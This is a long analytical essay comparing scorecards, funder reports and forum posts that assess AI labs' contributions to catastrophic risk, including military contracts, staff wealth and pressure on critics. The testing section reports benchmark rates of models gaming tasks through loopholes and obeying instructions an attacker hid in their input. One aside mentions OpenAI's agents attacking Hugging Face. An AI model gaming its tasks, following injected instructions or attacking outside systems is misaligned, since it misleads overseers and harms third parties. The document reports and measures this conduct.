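The institute added two indicators to the current harms domain in 2026. One records publicly reported incidents and the company's response. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about thirty targets and had broken into a few. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with the authorities and published a report. Critics thought the report contained too little technical detail.

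OpenAI's entry includes lawsuits over a suicide and a fatal overdose. It also describes a 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier. Twelve employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's conversations as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the police, but the company did not do so. Sam Altman later apologised and promised stronger rules for contacting the police.

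These incidents are good evidence about how a company responds when someone warns it of danger. They are weaker evidence about its contribution to catastrophe, because a company with many users will probably have more incidents than an equally careless company with few. The evidence also ends before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

The other new indicator covers military use. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the terms barred DeepMind's technology from military and surveillance applications. In 2018, after employees protested against work on drone footage, Google published principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. It removed those exclusions in February 2025. By May 2026 it had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, although about 600 employees, many of them at DeepMind, had urged it not to deepen its military partnerships.

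OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024 and partnered with the weapons company Anduril that December to work on defences against drones. Anthropic launched models for American national security agencies in June 2025 and designed them to refuse fewer requests involving classified material. But in February 2026 it rejected a Pentagon demand to allow any lawful use of Claude, insisting on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never applied to an American company, and Anthropic sued.

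Two days after Anthropic's chief executive published his refusal, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. After public criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. An assessor judging only conduct can credit Anthropic for refusing, but one counting effects also has to ask whether the refusal left the armed forces with less AI or mainly changed which company supplied it. The quick agreement with OpenAI suggests that the refusal mainly changed the supplier, although the dispute may also have helped produce the added clause.

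Reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, calling its engagements "questionable". They referred to a reported link between Claude and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. The strike killed between 175 and 180 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. According to press reports, Claude was part of a military system that may have helped select the target. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this, and the military was still investigating when the institute collected its evidence. Dario Amodei said he didn't know how the armed forces had used Claude, but that the use wouldn't have crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. The institute warns that some of its military evidence is contested or unverified.

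This criticism had little visible effect on the scores. Anthropic's grade for current harms rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, even though the institute added the military indicator. If experts gave the nine indicators in that domain equal weight, military use would make up one fifty-fourth of the overall score. A fall from A+ to F on that indicator would then lower a company's overall score by 0.08 points, while Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38. The experts' actual weights are unknown, but an indicator would need a very large weight to change the order of the top three.

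The institute admits several other limits. It relies mainly on public information, so it can't always distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. It can't check most of the companies' statements and has to assume that official reports are true. It also can't assess how much the companies spend on protecting their models from theft, and it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure. It accepts that its evidence on current harms misses much of the damage, including the concentration of power.

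### AI Lab Watch and its numbers

For AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman listed actions that he thought would make AI safer and scored companies on whether they took them. His weighted categories in 2024 included deployment, risk assessment, training, security, internal governance and alignment research. He gave the results as percentages.

A critic whose organization had co-sponsored SB 1047 disputed many of the weights. He thought the site concentrated on AI systems escaping human control and neglected other extreme risks, such as biological weapons. He complained that in the training category a company could earn twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check) as for red teaming (trying to provoke dangerous behaviour). Red teaming is easier for an outsider to verify. He also thought the security scores looked reversed,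 since large technology companies have spent many years protecting valuable data and start-ups have not.

This dispute was partly about facts, but also about effects. Giving one practice twice as many points as another makes sense only if the first does more to reduce risk, or is better evidence that the company will reduce it. So even a scorecard that grades only conduct contains guesses about effects, though only the effects of practices within the company.

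The deployment category caused a related dispute because it penalised companies for publishing their models' weights. Anyone can download and modify a model whose weights are public, so publication spreads the technology and makes misuse harder to prevent. The same critic replied that publishing weights wasn't clearly harmful at the time. Another reader at first defended the criterion, then decided it was a mistake. He thought a company with a sound process for assessing risk should lose no points for publishing the weights of a fairly weak model, and that releasing models like those then available was probably good on balance. Stein-Perlman agreed that the criterion was flawed, but didn't think correcting it would change any company's score.

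He also suggested a case that his criteria couldn't handle. A perfectly responsible company might release a risky model to alert people to the danger, if that benefit outweighed the direct risk of catastrophe and other harms. The company could then get a bad mark for deployment even though releasing the model was a good action, because the criteria don't cover this effect on public beliefs. He pointed out that including every such exception would make the scorecard harder to use and understand.

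The critic also wanted points for how companies treat legislation, because he had seen some oppose SB 1047 much more strongly than others. He thought this might distinguish the companies better than the existing categories did. By July 2024, Stein-Perlman had added separate pages on policy advocacy and integrity.

When Stein-Perlman rewrote the scorecard in May 2025, he said in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he still didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. A reader asked why it then displayed so many numbers. Stein-Perlman answered that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. One of the site's designers added that they helped readers find the interesting parts, usually where companies' scores differed most or were unusually high or low. Another reader asked what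 a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant.

The percentage of available points a company earns on a scorecard can help a reader find differences between companies, but it doesn't measure how much risk the company has removed. A company could earn half the points and leave almost all the danger in place if the practices it neglected were the ones that mattered.

Stein-Perlman said at the launch that he planned to keep the site up to date, but he last updated it in September 2025, too early to cover Anthropic's new scaling policy.

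### Grades for written promises

In a paper published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored AI companies' policies against criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best existing policy on every criterion. Suppose one company scores 60% and 10% on two equally important criteria, and another scores 10% and 60%. Each averages 35%, but a company that copied the better half of each policy would score 60%. For the twelve real policies, the ceiling was 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in risk governance, where the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. This comparison is useful evidence against a company that calls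 a promise impractical when a competitor has already made it.

Low scores often reflect vague wording. In many policies, the company "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, and it is unclear who makes the final decision. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and most scored near zero on promises to look for previously unknown dangers. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to an executive risk officer.

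The Future of Life Institute's experts gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, which makes Anthropic look much closer to good practice than the 34% score does. The two grades use different scales, and the B- is for a later version of the policy. Both scorecards rank Anthropic first, but whether its policy is adequate depends on the standard the grader chooses.

Stelling and colleagues discuss effects more often than their scoring requires. Like the institute's reviewers, they warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could lead companies to weaken their standards together. They also think a strong commitment can improve industry norms by showing other companies what is feasible. They expect AI's apparent potential to create race pressure that pushes companies to put speed before safety.

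Stelling and colleagues also explain that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. They say it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law may give companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework contains fewer definite promises to break. A low score given because a framework is vague may therefore indicate how useful the framework will be to regulators, as well as how the company manages its risks.

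### Testing the models instead

A company's grade can also differ from how safely its products behave. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the institute's scores don't certify how individual models perform in use. The AI safety start-up Gray Swan tests models directly, and its Frontier Hazard Tracker covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

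One benchmark measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without completing its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and two of Anthropic's models in 4.1%, but Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it in 62.8%. Another benchmark tests whether a model obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on this test, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time. Google's models are therefore near both ends of the tracker, depending on the model and the danger, and the company's single C grade doesn't show this variation.

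These tests cover even fewer channels than the three scorecards do. They measure part of own-system risk and leave out lobbying, whistleblowing and military contracts. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety, which would be an effect on industry norms. Higher scores after publication could be some evidence of this, though companies might have improved their models anyway. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently, but it has developed 12 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose open models did poorly on the tracker.

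### The case for grading only conduct

Scorecard makers can defend their narrow scope on practical grounds. Outsiders can use documents to correct mistakes about a company's conduct. The critic of AI Lab Watch, for example, could link to particular Meta papers that he thought the site had overlooked. But no document could settle a disagreement between two careful people about what the world would be like without a company.

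Companies can also act on grades for conduct, for example by appointing an internal auditor, but they can't reverse the effect of having been founded. Stelling and colleagues argue that public assessment can put reputational pressure on a company, show it which gaps to close and help regulators decide where voluntary promises are insufficient. An assessment can do all this without judging whether the company should exist.

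The defence applies better to their paper than to the Future of Life Institute's index, because readers can check the paper's scores one by one. The institute publishes its evidence, but outsiders can't reconstruct how seven experts turned that evidence into grades, because each expert chose their own weights in private.

A lab's funding and the number of researchers it has hired are often easier to document than its safety culture, so how hard an effect is to document doesn't fully explain which channels the scorecards leave out. Graders also have no agreed standard for scoring funding or hiring. Stelling and colleagues could borrow rules about audits from aviation and banking, but those industries have no rule for how much investment a company may attract before it makes a race more dangerous. A grader who deducted points for a large funding round would have to assume that the money did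 more harm than good, and Anthropic's critics and defenders disagree about that.

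## Which channels recur across the lists?

The scorecards barely cover funding or hiring, but the other documents often do. Of the eleven documents, five weigh capital and six weigh talent. The table shows all 143 codes, starting with the channels that the most documents weigh. W means weighed, M mentioned, C conduct only, and a dash absent.

| Channel | Weighed | Carlsmith | Raemon | Remmelt 2025 | Samin | Remmelt 2024 | 80,000 Hours | Open Philanthropy | Tallinn | Future of Life Institute | AI Lab Watch | Stelling and colleagues |
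|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race pressure | 8 | W | W | W | W | W | W | – | M | W | – | W |
| Public beliefs and trust | 8 | W | W | W | W | W | W | W | W | C | M | C |
| Safety research | 7 | W | W | W | W | W | W | W | M | C | C | M |
| Policy influence | 7 | W | W | W | W | W | W | W | – | C | C | M |
| Acceleration | 6 | W | W | W | W | W | W | – | M | C | – | – |
| Own-system risk | 6 | W | W | W | C | W | W | – | – | W | C | C |
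| Talent | 6 | W | – | W | W | W | W | W | M | M | – | – |
| Industry norms | 5 | W | M | W | M | – | W | – | – | W | – | W |
| Capital | 5 | – | – | W | W | M | W | W | W | – | – | – |
| Diffusion | 5 | – | W | W | – | W | W | W | – | M | C | – |
| Critics' independence | 4 | W | – | M | C | W | W | M | W | C | C | C |
| State and military use | 1 | – | M | W | M | – | – | – | – | C | – | – |
| Protective use | 0 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | C | – | – |

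Race pressure and public beliefs tie as the most common channels. Acceleration, the harm that Remmelt thinks outweighs everything else, ties for fifth. The four posts on Anthropic and the two documents about working at labs all weigh race pressure, public beliefs, safety research, policy influence and acceleration. The order among these five therefore depends only on the funders and the scorecards, none of which weighs acceleration.

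Differences of one or two in the count mean little. For example, Remmelt wrote two of the eleven documents. If we count them as one, acceleration, own-system risk and talent each fall to five, the same as industry norms and capital. The ranks of the first four channels don't change.

### Which way each channel points

For 45 of the 68 W's, the author thinks the channel raises risk, for 14 that it lowers risk, and for nine that it does both. Every author who weighs acceleration, own-system risk or critics' independence thinks that channel raises risk.

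Assessors agree that the labs speed up AI development, but not on how much or which work causes it. 80,000 Hours thinks that training larger models with more data and computing power contributes most, and that fine-tuning and building applications contribute less. An assessor who follows training runs and one who follows product launches could therefore disagree about how much the same lab speeds up AI development.

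OpenAI has argued that developing AI quickly and releasing it in stages makes the world safer, because society can adapt as the technology improves. 80,000 Hours replies that Sam Altman's pursuit of large computing ventures casts doubt on his sincerity, but doesn't refute the general argument. Open Philanthropy came closest to counting progress as a benefit when it wrote that it expected continuing AI research to be good for society at large. It was giving an opinion about the technology and didn't say whether OpenAI would bring it sooner, so the dash in the table seems right. If the remark were read as a favourable judgement of acceleration, the count would rise to seven and the assessments would no longer be unanimous.

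Seven of the eight documents that weigh race pressure count it only as a harm. 80,000 Hours counts it as both a harm and a benefit. It worries about rivals racing each other, but also suggests that a responsible company could gain enough control to prevent a dangerous release by acquiring or merging with another project.

Six documents list safety research as a benefit, and one, Remmelt's 2024 post, lists it as a harm. That post was about researchers who join a lab. In 2025, writing about Anthropic as a whole, Remmelt accepted that its research had a slight benefit. 80,000 Hours accepts that safety work can speed up AI, but guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance. It adds that people disagree a great deal about which research has done so.

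The Future of Life Institute's reviewers questioned popular lines of research, such as interpretability and monitoring a model's written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". They argued that this research may not be enough, which is a much weaker criticism than Remmelt's claim that it does harm, so the code remains "conduct only".

Open Philanthropy counted safety research in favour of its grant to OpenAI, but the grant was not restricted to that research. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing general support, which a lab can also spend on making its models more capable. The grant could therefore contribute to both safety research and acceleration, in proportions that depended on OpenAI.

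The documents are most evenly split on policy influence, with four saying it raises risk and three saying it lowers it. Carlsmith counts it as a benefit, even though he doesn't know the details of Anthropic's advocacy and thinks he might push harder for regulation than the company does. Part of the disagreement arises because his entry is largely about what a frontier company is well placed to do, while Remmelt and Samin base their 2025 entries on what Anthropic did about SB 1047.

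The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with calling for global institutions that could slow AI development when necessary, and also tells it to bring its policy positions into line with its safety commitments. The Institute can include both in a scorecard without deciding which matters more, but anyone adding up OpenAI's effects on AI risk would have to decide.

The assessments disagree more about industry norms than about any other channel with so few entries. Carlsmith counts them as a benefit, Remmelt and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers as a harm, and 80,000 Hours and Stelling and colleagues as both. 80,000 Hours warns that an irresponsible company can make disregard for governance and security normal across the industry. Raemon and Samin mention norms without saying whether the effect is good or bad. If they had, the channel would have seven W's, as many as safety research.

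### When one word covers several effects

Carlsmith uses "race dynamics" in two senses. He counts it as a harm that Anthropic makes race dynamics worse, meaning that it puts pressure on its rivals. This belongs under race pressure. He later says that race dynamics could lead Anthropic itself to develop AI in catastrophically dangerous ways. Here the pressure comes from rivals, and the harm belongs under own-system risk. Other people use the phrase when they only mean that a lab is moving fast, which belongs under acceleration.

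80,000 Hours separates some of these effects in a footnote. It says that progress at one company could speed up another, or make it more dangerous, by giving it a reason to race (race pressure) or through leaks and published findings (diffusion). The review's 2023 version, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, also warned that a careless lab could draw incautious newcomers into the field through hype or by releasing its work openly. An assessor who writes only "bad for race dynamics" might mean any of these effects, which have different remedies. Keeping research secret would reduce leaks, for example, but it wouldn't stop a rival from cutting its safety tests to match a release date.

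"Talent" is at least as ambiguous. Critics mostly use it to mean that a lab's reputation for safety draws people into making its models more capable. Carlsmith is concerned about the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic, though he sees some advantage in having more colleagues with a similar focus. A researcher who moves there from a non-profit strengthens Anthropic's safety team but weakens the non-profit's. Open Philanthropy instead expected better careers for safety researchers outside OpenAI.

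If talent were split into two channels, four documents would weigh the recruitment of people who make models more capable: Remmelt's two, Samin's and the career review. Three would weigh the movement or training of people who work on safety: Carlsmith's, Open Philanthropy's and the career review. The career review counts here because 80,000 Hours hopes that some people will learn skills at a lab and use them to reduce risk later. Neither channel would rank more than a place or two above critics' independence, and talent would no longer look like one of the better-covered subjects.

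Effects on public beliefs split in a similar way, into beliefs about the technology and beliefs about the labs, which explains much of the apparent disagreement about them. Open Philanthropy hoped that OpenAI would make work on AI risk more respectable, and Carlsmith hopes that Anthropic will share evidence of danger. Both hopes concern beliefs about the technology, while Remmelt, Samin and Tallinn mainly worry that people will trust a lab too much. These views are compatible, and Carlsmith holds both. Raemon fits neither group neatly, because he worries that Anthropic's talk of a lasting lead will persuade others to race for one.

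### Two hard coding decisions

The first hard decision is whether race pressure counts only when an author attributes it to a particular lab. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers and Stelling and colleagues both warned against tying safeguards to competitors' behaviour, but neither group estimated how much weaker race pressure would be without Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Both have a W in the table because they describe how companies' choices affect other companies and say that the effect makes things worse. The case is stronger for the institute, because its reviewers were discussing the policies of companies they had graded. A stricter reader would remove both W's. Race pressure would then fall from eight to six, level with acceleration, leaving public beliefs alone in first place.

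Remmelt's 2024 post is also a borderline case for race pressure. The post itself mostly describes how competition changes the labs, but it has a W because he said in the discussion below it that OpenAI's push to scale up its models had led Google and others to copy it and compete. Without that discussion, the strict count would be five. A more generous reader could include the 2023 Semafor interview in which Tallinn called Anthropic's founding a form of proliferation, which would raise the original count from eight to nine.

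Combining race pressure with acceleration would avoid some of these difficulties. The combined channel would have eight W's, because every document that weighs acceleration also weighs race pressure. But it would hide Raemon's distinction between shorter timelines and worse ones.

The second hard decision is how to treat a lab's use of its own models for protection. 80,000 Hours calls this "defensive deployment" and notes that people disagree about whether it will be possible. For AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman (2025) graded companies on planning, including their plans for using their systems to make the world safer. Google DeepMind scored 26%, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0%.

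Protective use, as defined here, requires a user outside the lab, so none of this counts towards it. If the definition included the lab's own use, 80,000 Hours would get a W, as would Raemon, for his hope that Anthropic's system might help to end the danger, and Carlsmith, for the possibility of automated alignment research. The count for protective use would then rise from zero to three, and AI Lab Watch's dash would become a C.

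The narrower definition avoids crediting Carlsmith twice for the same work, since automated alignment research already counts as safety research. It also separates whether a lab will use its best systems well from whether anyone else will get to use them. But the higher count is more useful for a reader who mainly wants to know whether assessors have thought about AI as a defence.

### How the pattern varies by type of author

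The four documents by critics, counting Raemon's, have 34 W's in total. In 31 cases the author thinks the channel raises risk, and the three exceptions are all safety research. Remmelt accounts for 20 of the 34, which pulls the average up to 8.5 channels per document.

Carlsmith and 80,000 Hours, who write about whether to join a lab, weigh an average of ten channels each. They supply seven of the nine cases in which a channel could either raise or lower risk. Someone advising on a job, or explaining why he took one, has to discuss both possible benefits and possible harms, whereas a critic can make a case by listing harms alone.

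The two funders weigh nine channels between them, and six of those entries are benefits. Both count capital as lowering risk. Carlsmith and Raemon leave it out, while Remmelt and Samin, in their posts on Anthropic, count it as a harm. Capital is therefore the clearest case in which an author's position predicts the entry, because the two documents that list only a benefit from money for labs come from people who supplied some. The funders may still be right, since they also know more than most outsiders about what their money bought.

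The three scorecards contain 15 of the table's 17 C's but only five W's, four of them harms and one in both directions. Samin's post has the other two C's, for own-system risk and critics' independence. On those two channels, it is more like a scorecard than like the other posts about Anthropic.

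## Which channels are usually left out, and who has noticed?

Of the eleven documents, ten leave out protective use, seven leave out state and military use, five leave out capital, and four leave out diffusion. Only Raemon leaves out critics' independence, but just four authors say whether it raises or lowers risk. Two other omissions don't show up in the counts. Most entries for talent cover recruitment rather than the companies that former staff go on to start, and authors who discuss capital usually say more about money going into a lab than about the fortunes its founders and staff make there. Industry norms appear no more often than diffusion, but they are hardly neglected, since Carlsmith and Remmelt take opposite sides on them.

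### Defenders who use the models

Protective use mainly helps by giving defenders a head start. A lab builds a model that can find flaws in software and lets the people who maintain important programs use it first, so they can repair the flaws and send out updates. Suppose the model can find 80 flaws in a program. If the maintainers get it six months before attackers have anything similar, and repair ten flaws a month, 20 will be left when attackers catch up, instead of the 80 there would be if everyone got the model on the same day. Users also have to install the repairs, which can take longer than writing them.

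In April 2026, Anthropic gave some defenders a head start by withholding its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release and letting selected companies and open-source groups use it to search their own software for flaws. Mozilla said that one release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws the model had found.

An assessor can't simply credit Anthropic with all those repairs. A model that finds flaws for Mozilla could also find them for a thief, so part of the benefit is protection from a danger that Anthropic helped to create. The head start was a real gain if a competitor would otherwise have released a similar model to everybody a few months later, but the gain is smaller if nobody else would have built one for several years, because many of the flaws might have stayed hidden.

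Outsiders also use the models for safety research. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* notes that frontier labs give METR, which tests their models, substantial free access to them. Without such access, outside researchers would have to rely more on what the labs choose to publish. But a lab that can withdraw access has some power over the tester.

None of the documents argues that protective use is harmful or too small to matter, and the Future of Life Institute treats access for outside researchers as good conduct. Timing explains part of the omission, because all four posts about Anthropic as a company appeared before Mythos. But outside researchers were already studying the labs' models in 2025, and spies whom Anthropic caught that September had found Claude Code useful for breaking into computers. Defenders could presumably have used it to look for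 the same weaknesses. The documents don't show whether their authors dismissed such uses or never thought of them.

### What governments gain

A government with a capable model can read more intercepted messages, consider more targets and break into computers faster. Commanders may act on a model's mistake before anyone checks it. A leader who needs fewer soldiers, analysts and officials needs the consent of fewer people, which makes it easier to seize power or crush opposition. A rival state may respond by rushing its own AI programme and testing less.

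The opposing argument, which Raemon describes as part of Anthropic's strategy, is that a secure Western lead would leave room to slow down. That argument holds only if Western countries do slow down and their rivals don't respond to the lead by racing harder.

Both OpenAI and Google had agreed by May 2026 to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Only Remmelt says whether this channel raises or lowers AI risk, and he counts it as a harm. Raemon and Samin mention it without judging its effect.

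Some of these gaps may exist because authors assess one lab at a time. OpenAI quickly reached an agreement with the Pentagon after Anthropic refused, which suggests that a single company's decision may hardly change what the armed forces can do. An author who asks only what Anthropic adds could reasonably put the effect near zero. If three authors each did this for a different lab, all three would leave out the labs' combined effect, which might be large. However, none of the authors gives this reason.

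### Copying a competitor's model

Through distillation, a developer can learn a good deal from a competitor without seeing its code. The developer sends the competitor's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This is much cheaper than discovering everything again, and the new model may not have the original's safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic has commercial reasons to complain, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the three companies' models improved.

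Distillation could leave a careful lab too little time to slow down when it needs to. Suppose Anthropic is 12 months ahead of a reckless developer and plans to spend eight of them on safety. If distillation cuts its lead to five months, the plan fails even if Anthropic's leaders keep their word. Carlsmith, who thinks the company may one day have to leave the race, doesn't discuss diffusion.

Raemon considered diffusion and judged it slight, but he was thinking about what Anthropic's research reveals. His estimate doesn't cover distillation, because a competitor can distil a model without reading the research behind it. Samin and Carlsmith both leave the channel out without saying why.

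Most authors who weigh diffusion count it only as a harm, though Open Philanthropy was less sure in 2017. One possible benefit is that no single company or government would control the technology. This is a reason to consider who receives a technique, though not every leak would help.

### Companies that former staff start

Techniques also spread when researchers leave a lab. They have learned there how to train large models, and the lab's success makes them attractive to investors. If they fall out with its leaders or want more control, they can raise money and start a competing lab, though it may be more careful than the one they left.

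Anthropic is the best-known company started by former OpenAI staff. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that it sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Two of OpenAI's most senior people have also started companies. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 and raised about $2 billion that year.

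Whether Anthropic's founding counts for or against OpenAI depends on whether Anthropic lowers risk, as Carlsmith believes, or does harm, as Remmelt believes. Either way, OpenAI is responsible for only part of the effect, because the same people might have started a lab together even if OpenAI had never existed.

In 2023, Tallinn called Anthropic's founding a form of proliferation. A forum commenter later wrote that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence had all acted in the name of safety, and that the result was much greater danger. If worry about AI repeatedly leads people to start companies that build it, a large part of a lab's effect may come from the next lab it inspires. Someone who assesses each company separately will probably miss this.

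Former staff also start organizations that watch the labs. One is Guidelight, whose co-founder and chief executive, Page Hedley, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) presents Hedley's career as a sign of how closely evaluators and the industry are connected. But if Guidelight catches a danger that outsiders would have missed, staff departures from OpenAI have also done some good.

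Anthropic is plainly not a small effect of OpenAI, so size can't explain why this effect gets so little attention. The selection of documents is part of the reason, because the only one that assesses OpenAI alone is Open Philanthropy's grant page, which predates Anthropic. In 2022, Hilton mentioned that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, but discussed only what OpenAI lost when they did.

### The fortunes of founders and staff

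Anthropic's share sale could also finance more new companies. Many of the company's roughly 5,300 employees will become millionaires when they sell their shares, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. But most public discussion has been about how much they will give away. The table shows the main sources of charitable money that Canelakes describes, with the share price behind each estimate.

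| Source | Estimated value | When it might become available |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | no timetable yet |
| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion at $95 | many employees can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | $53 billion at $95 | depends on the employees' gifts |
| The seven co-founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 | after a lock-up of up to a year |

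About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. The co-founders have promised 80% of their personal equity. Anthropic's filing for the share sale describes these promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

This money could reduce AI risk a good deal by paying for safety research, independent testing and policy work that no company would fund. The fund, the employees' pledged shares and the matching gifts were together worth about $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November, not counting the co-founders' pledges. If 2% of that went to AI safety over ten years, it would provide almost $290 million a year. By comparison, Protos reports that METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026.

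The 2% is invented, and the true share could be much lower. The founders haven't decided who will receive their money. Peter Singer, a philosopher whose work influences many technology donors, told KSL that he sees a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty, and animal charities hope for gifts too. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, said that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Fortune (2026) reported critics' complaint that most signatories of the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away most of their wealth, haven't yet done so. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which let them recommend grants later and aren't required to pay out each year.

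The harm comes from tying charities' budgets to Anthropic's share price. At the estimates above, and leaving out the founders, a $1 change in the share price changes the charitable total by about $1.6 billion. The shares fell 8.5% on 20 November, which at that rate cut the total by nearly $14 billion. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. A law that delayed Anthropic's next model could also lower the share price, so a charity expecting some of this money would have a financial reason to oppose the law, or at least not to campaign for it.

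Anthropic's fund may become even more sensitive to the share price. The board may give it another 2% of the company each time the value rises by 50% above a baseline, which TechCrunch reports is the $83 offer price. If the board did so when the shares reached $124.50, a 50% gain, the fund's value would more than double, from about $70 billion to about $148 billion.

Some of the money also goes into politics. In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. By March, Anthropic employees had given a combined $401,250 to the campaigns of four candidates who support AI safety regulation, by Transformer's count. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* points out that candidates can use these direct gifts in ways they can't use money from outside political groups. If these candidates win and pass good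 laws, the staff's wealth reduces risk. But the same gifts could help Anthropic get rules that suit it better than its competitors.

The founders were already wealthy when the forum authors wrote about Anthropic. In 2025 the company was planning a funding round at a $170 billion valuation, and Forbes later estimated that each co-founder owned about 1.8%. If they owned the same share in 2025, 80% of their combined equity was worth roughly $17 billion. The channel wasn't small, but some authors may not have known about the pledge, and others may have thought it too uncertain to count. 80,000 Hours notes that well-paid staff can give money away, and Tallinn discusses investors' returns, but neither considers what happens when a lab's own people become the main funders of its critics.

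### Critics with something to lose

A lab can reduce criticism by hiring people who would otherwise have criticised it, by changing their views once they work there, or by making outside groups depend on its employees' money. This can happen without anyone ordering them to keep quiet, because people may avoid making arguments that would upset their friends, reduce the value of their shares or discourage a donor.

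*Mikhail Samin's Shortform* compares Anthropic's use of its reputation for safety with OpenAI's earlier use of its non-profit structure to attract many talented people. Samin finds it very unclear whether Anthropic as an institution cares about safety.

A LessWrong commenter took the argument further in 2025 and concluded that Anthropic does more damage than OpenAI. The commenter liked some of Anthropic's research on alignment and controlling AI systems, but thought the company was more effective than any other at giving people who care about extinction incentives to sell out, repeat propaganda, silence themselves and accept the pursuit of profit and more capable models. The commenter thought OpenAI had been the worst in this respect while the Amodeis and Christiano worked there and Karnofsky sat on its board. The commenter's estimates of the effect varied by orders of magnitude, but all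 were negative.

Another participant in that discussion disagreed about the usual case. Their median guess was that Anthropic does 75 units of harm for each dollar it spends, if an average AI company does 100. They thought that Anthropic makes competition worse, but that a superintelligence under its control would be a bit less likely to kill everyone. They still saw a significant chance, though below 50%, that Anthropic would turn out to be the worst company, because its partial concern for safety could make people feel secure and so prevent good regulation.

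The first commenter's comparison also depends on what Anthropic's staff would otherwise have done. Suppose the company employs 100 people who worry about extinction. If 70 of them would have worked at other labs and 20 would have done quiet research elsewhere, Anthropic's existence has removed only ten public critics. Those ten could still matter if they were unusually persuasive. But the commenter doesn't estimate how many critics were lost, which makes it hard to compare the lost criticism with OpenAI's larger role in speeding up AI.

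In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky answered the more general charge that working at an AI company is unethical. He said that too many AI companies don't want to slow down, and that if Anthropic left the race, they would welcome the better chance of winning and find it easier to recruit people who want to work at the frontier. This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks the others are racing only because of Anthropic. It doesn't answer the worry about silence, since Anthropic's staff could be right to stay in the race and still criticise it less than they should.

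Some Anthropic employees do speak openly. One who works on making its models more capable has written that there is around a 25% chance this work is a horrible mistake. Carlsmith, who joined partly to help design Claude's character, can publish most of his views without the company's approval. But when other employees keep quiet, there are no comments from them to count.

The pressure on outside groups is easier to trace. Anthropic's February 2026 scaling policy calls for independent reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, has acknowledged that many of his colleagues belong socially to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" to the non-profits that might do these reviews, according to Transformer. The non-profits handle this conflict differently. Epoch AI, unlike METR, accepts money from large labs. FAR AI and the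 Center for AI Safety have published no policy on gifts from lab employees.

People in the effective altruism movement have noticed a change in their own community. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems* warns that charities may pitch separately to Anthropic's staff and become less honest to win donations. Its author thinks this would damage the trust that lets grantees speak frankly to their funders. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (May 2026), abrahamrowe compared his unease with what he felt about six months before FTX collapsed, when money was pouring into the movement and he thought its standards were slipping. He drafted a post about it then and regretted not publishing it.

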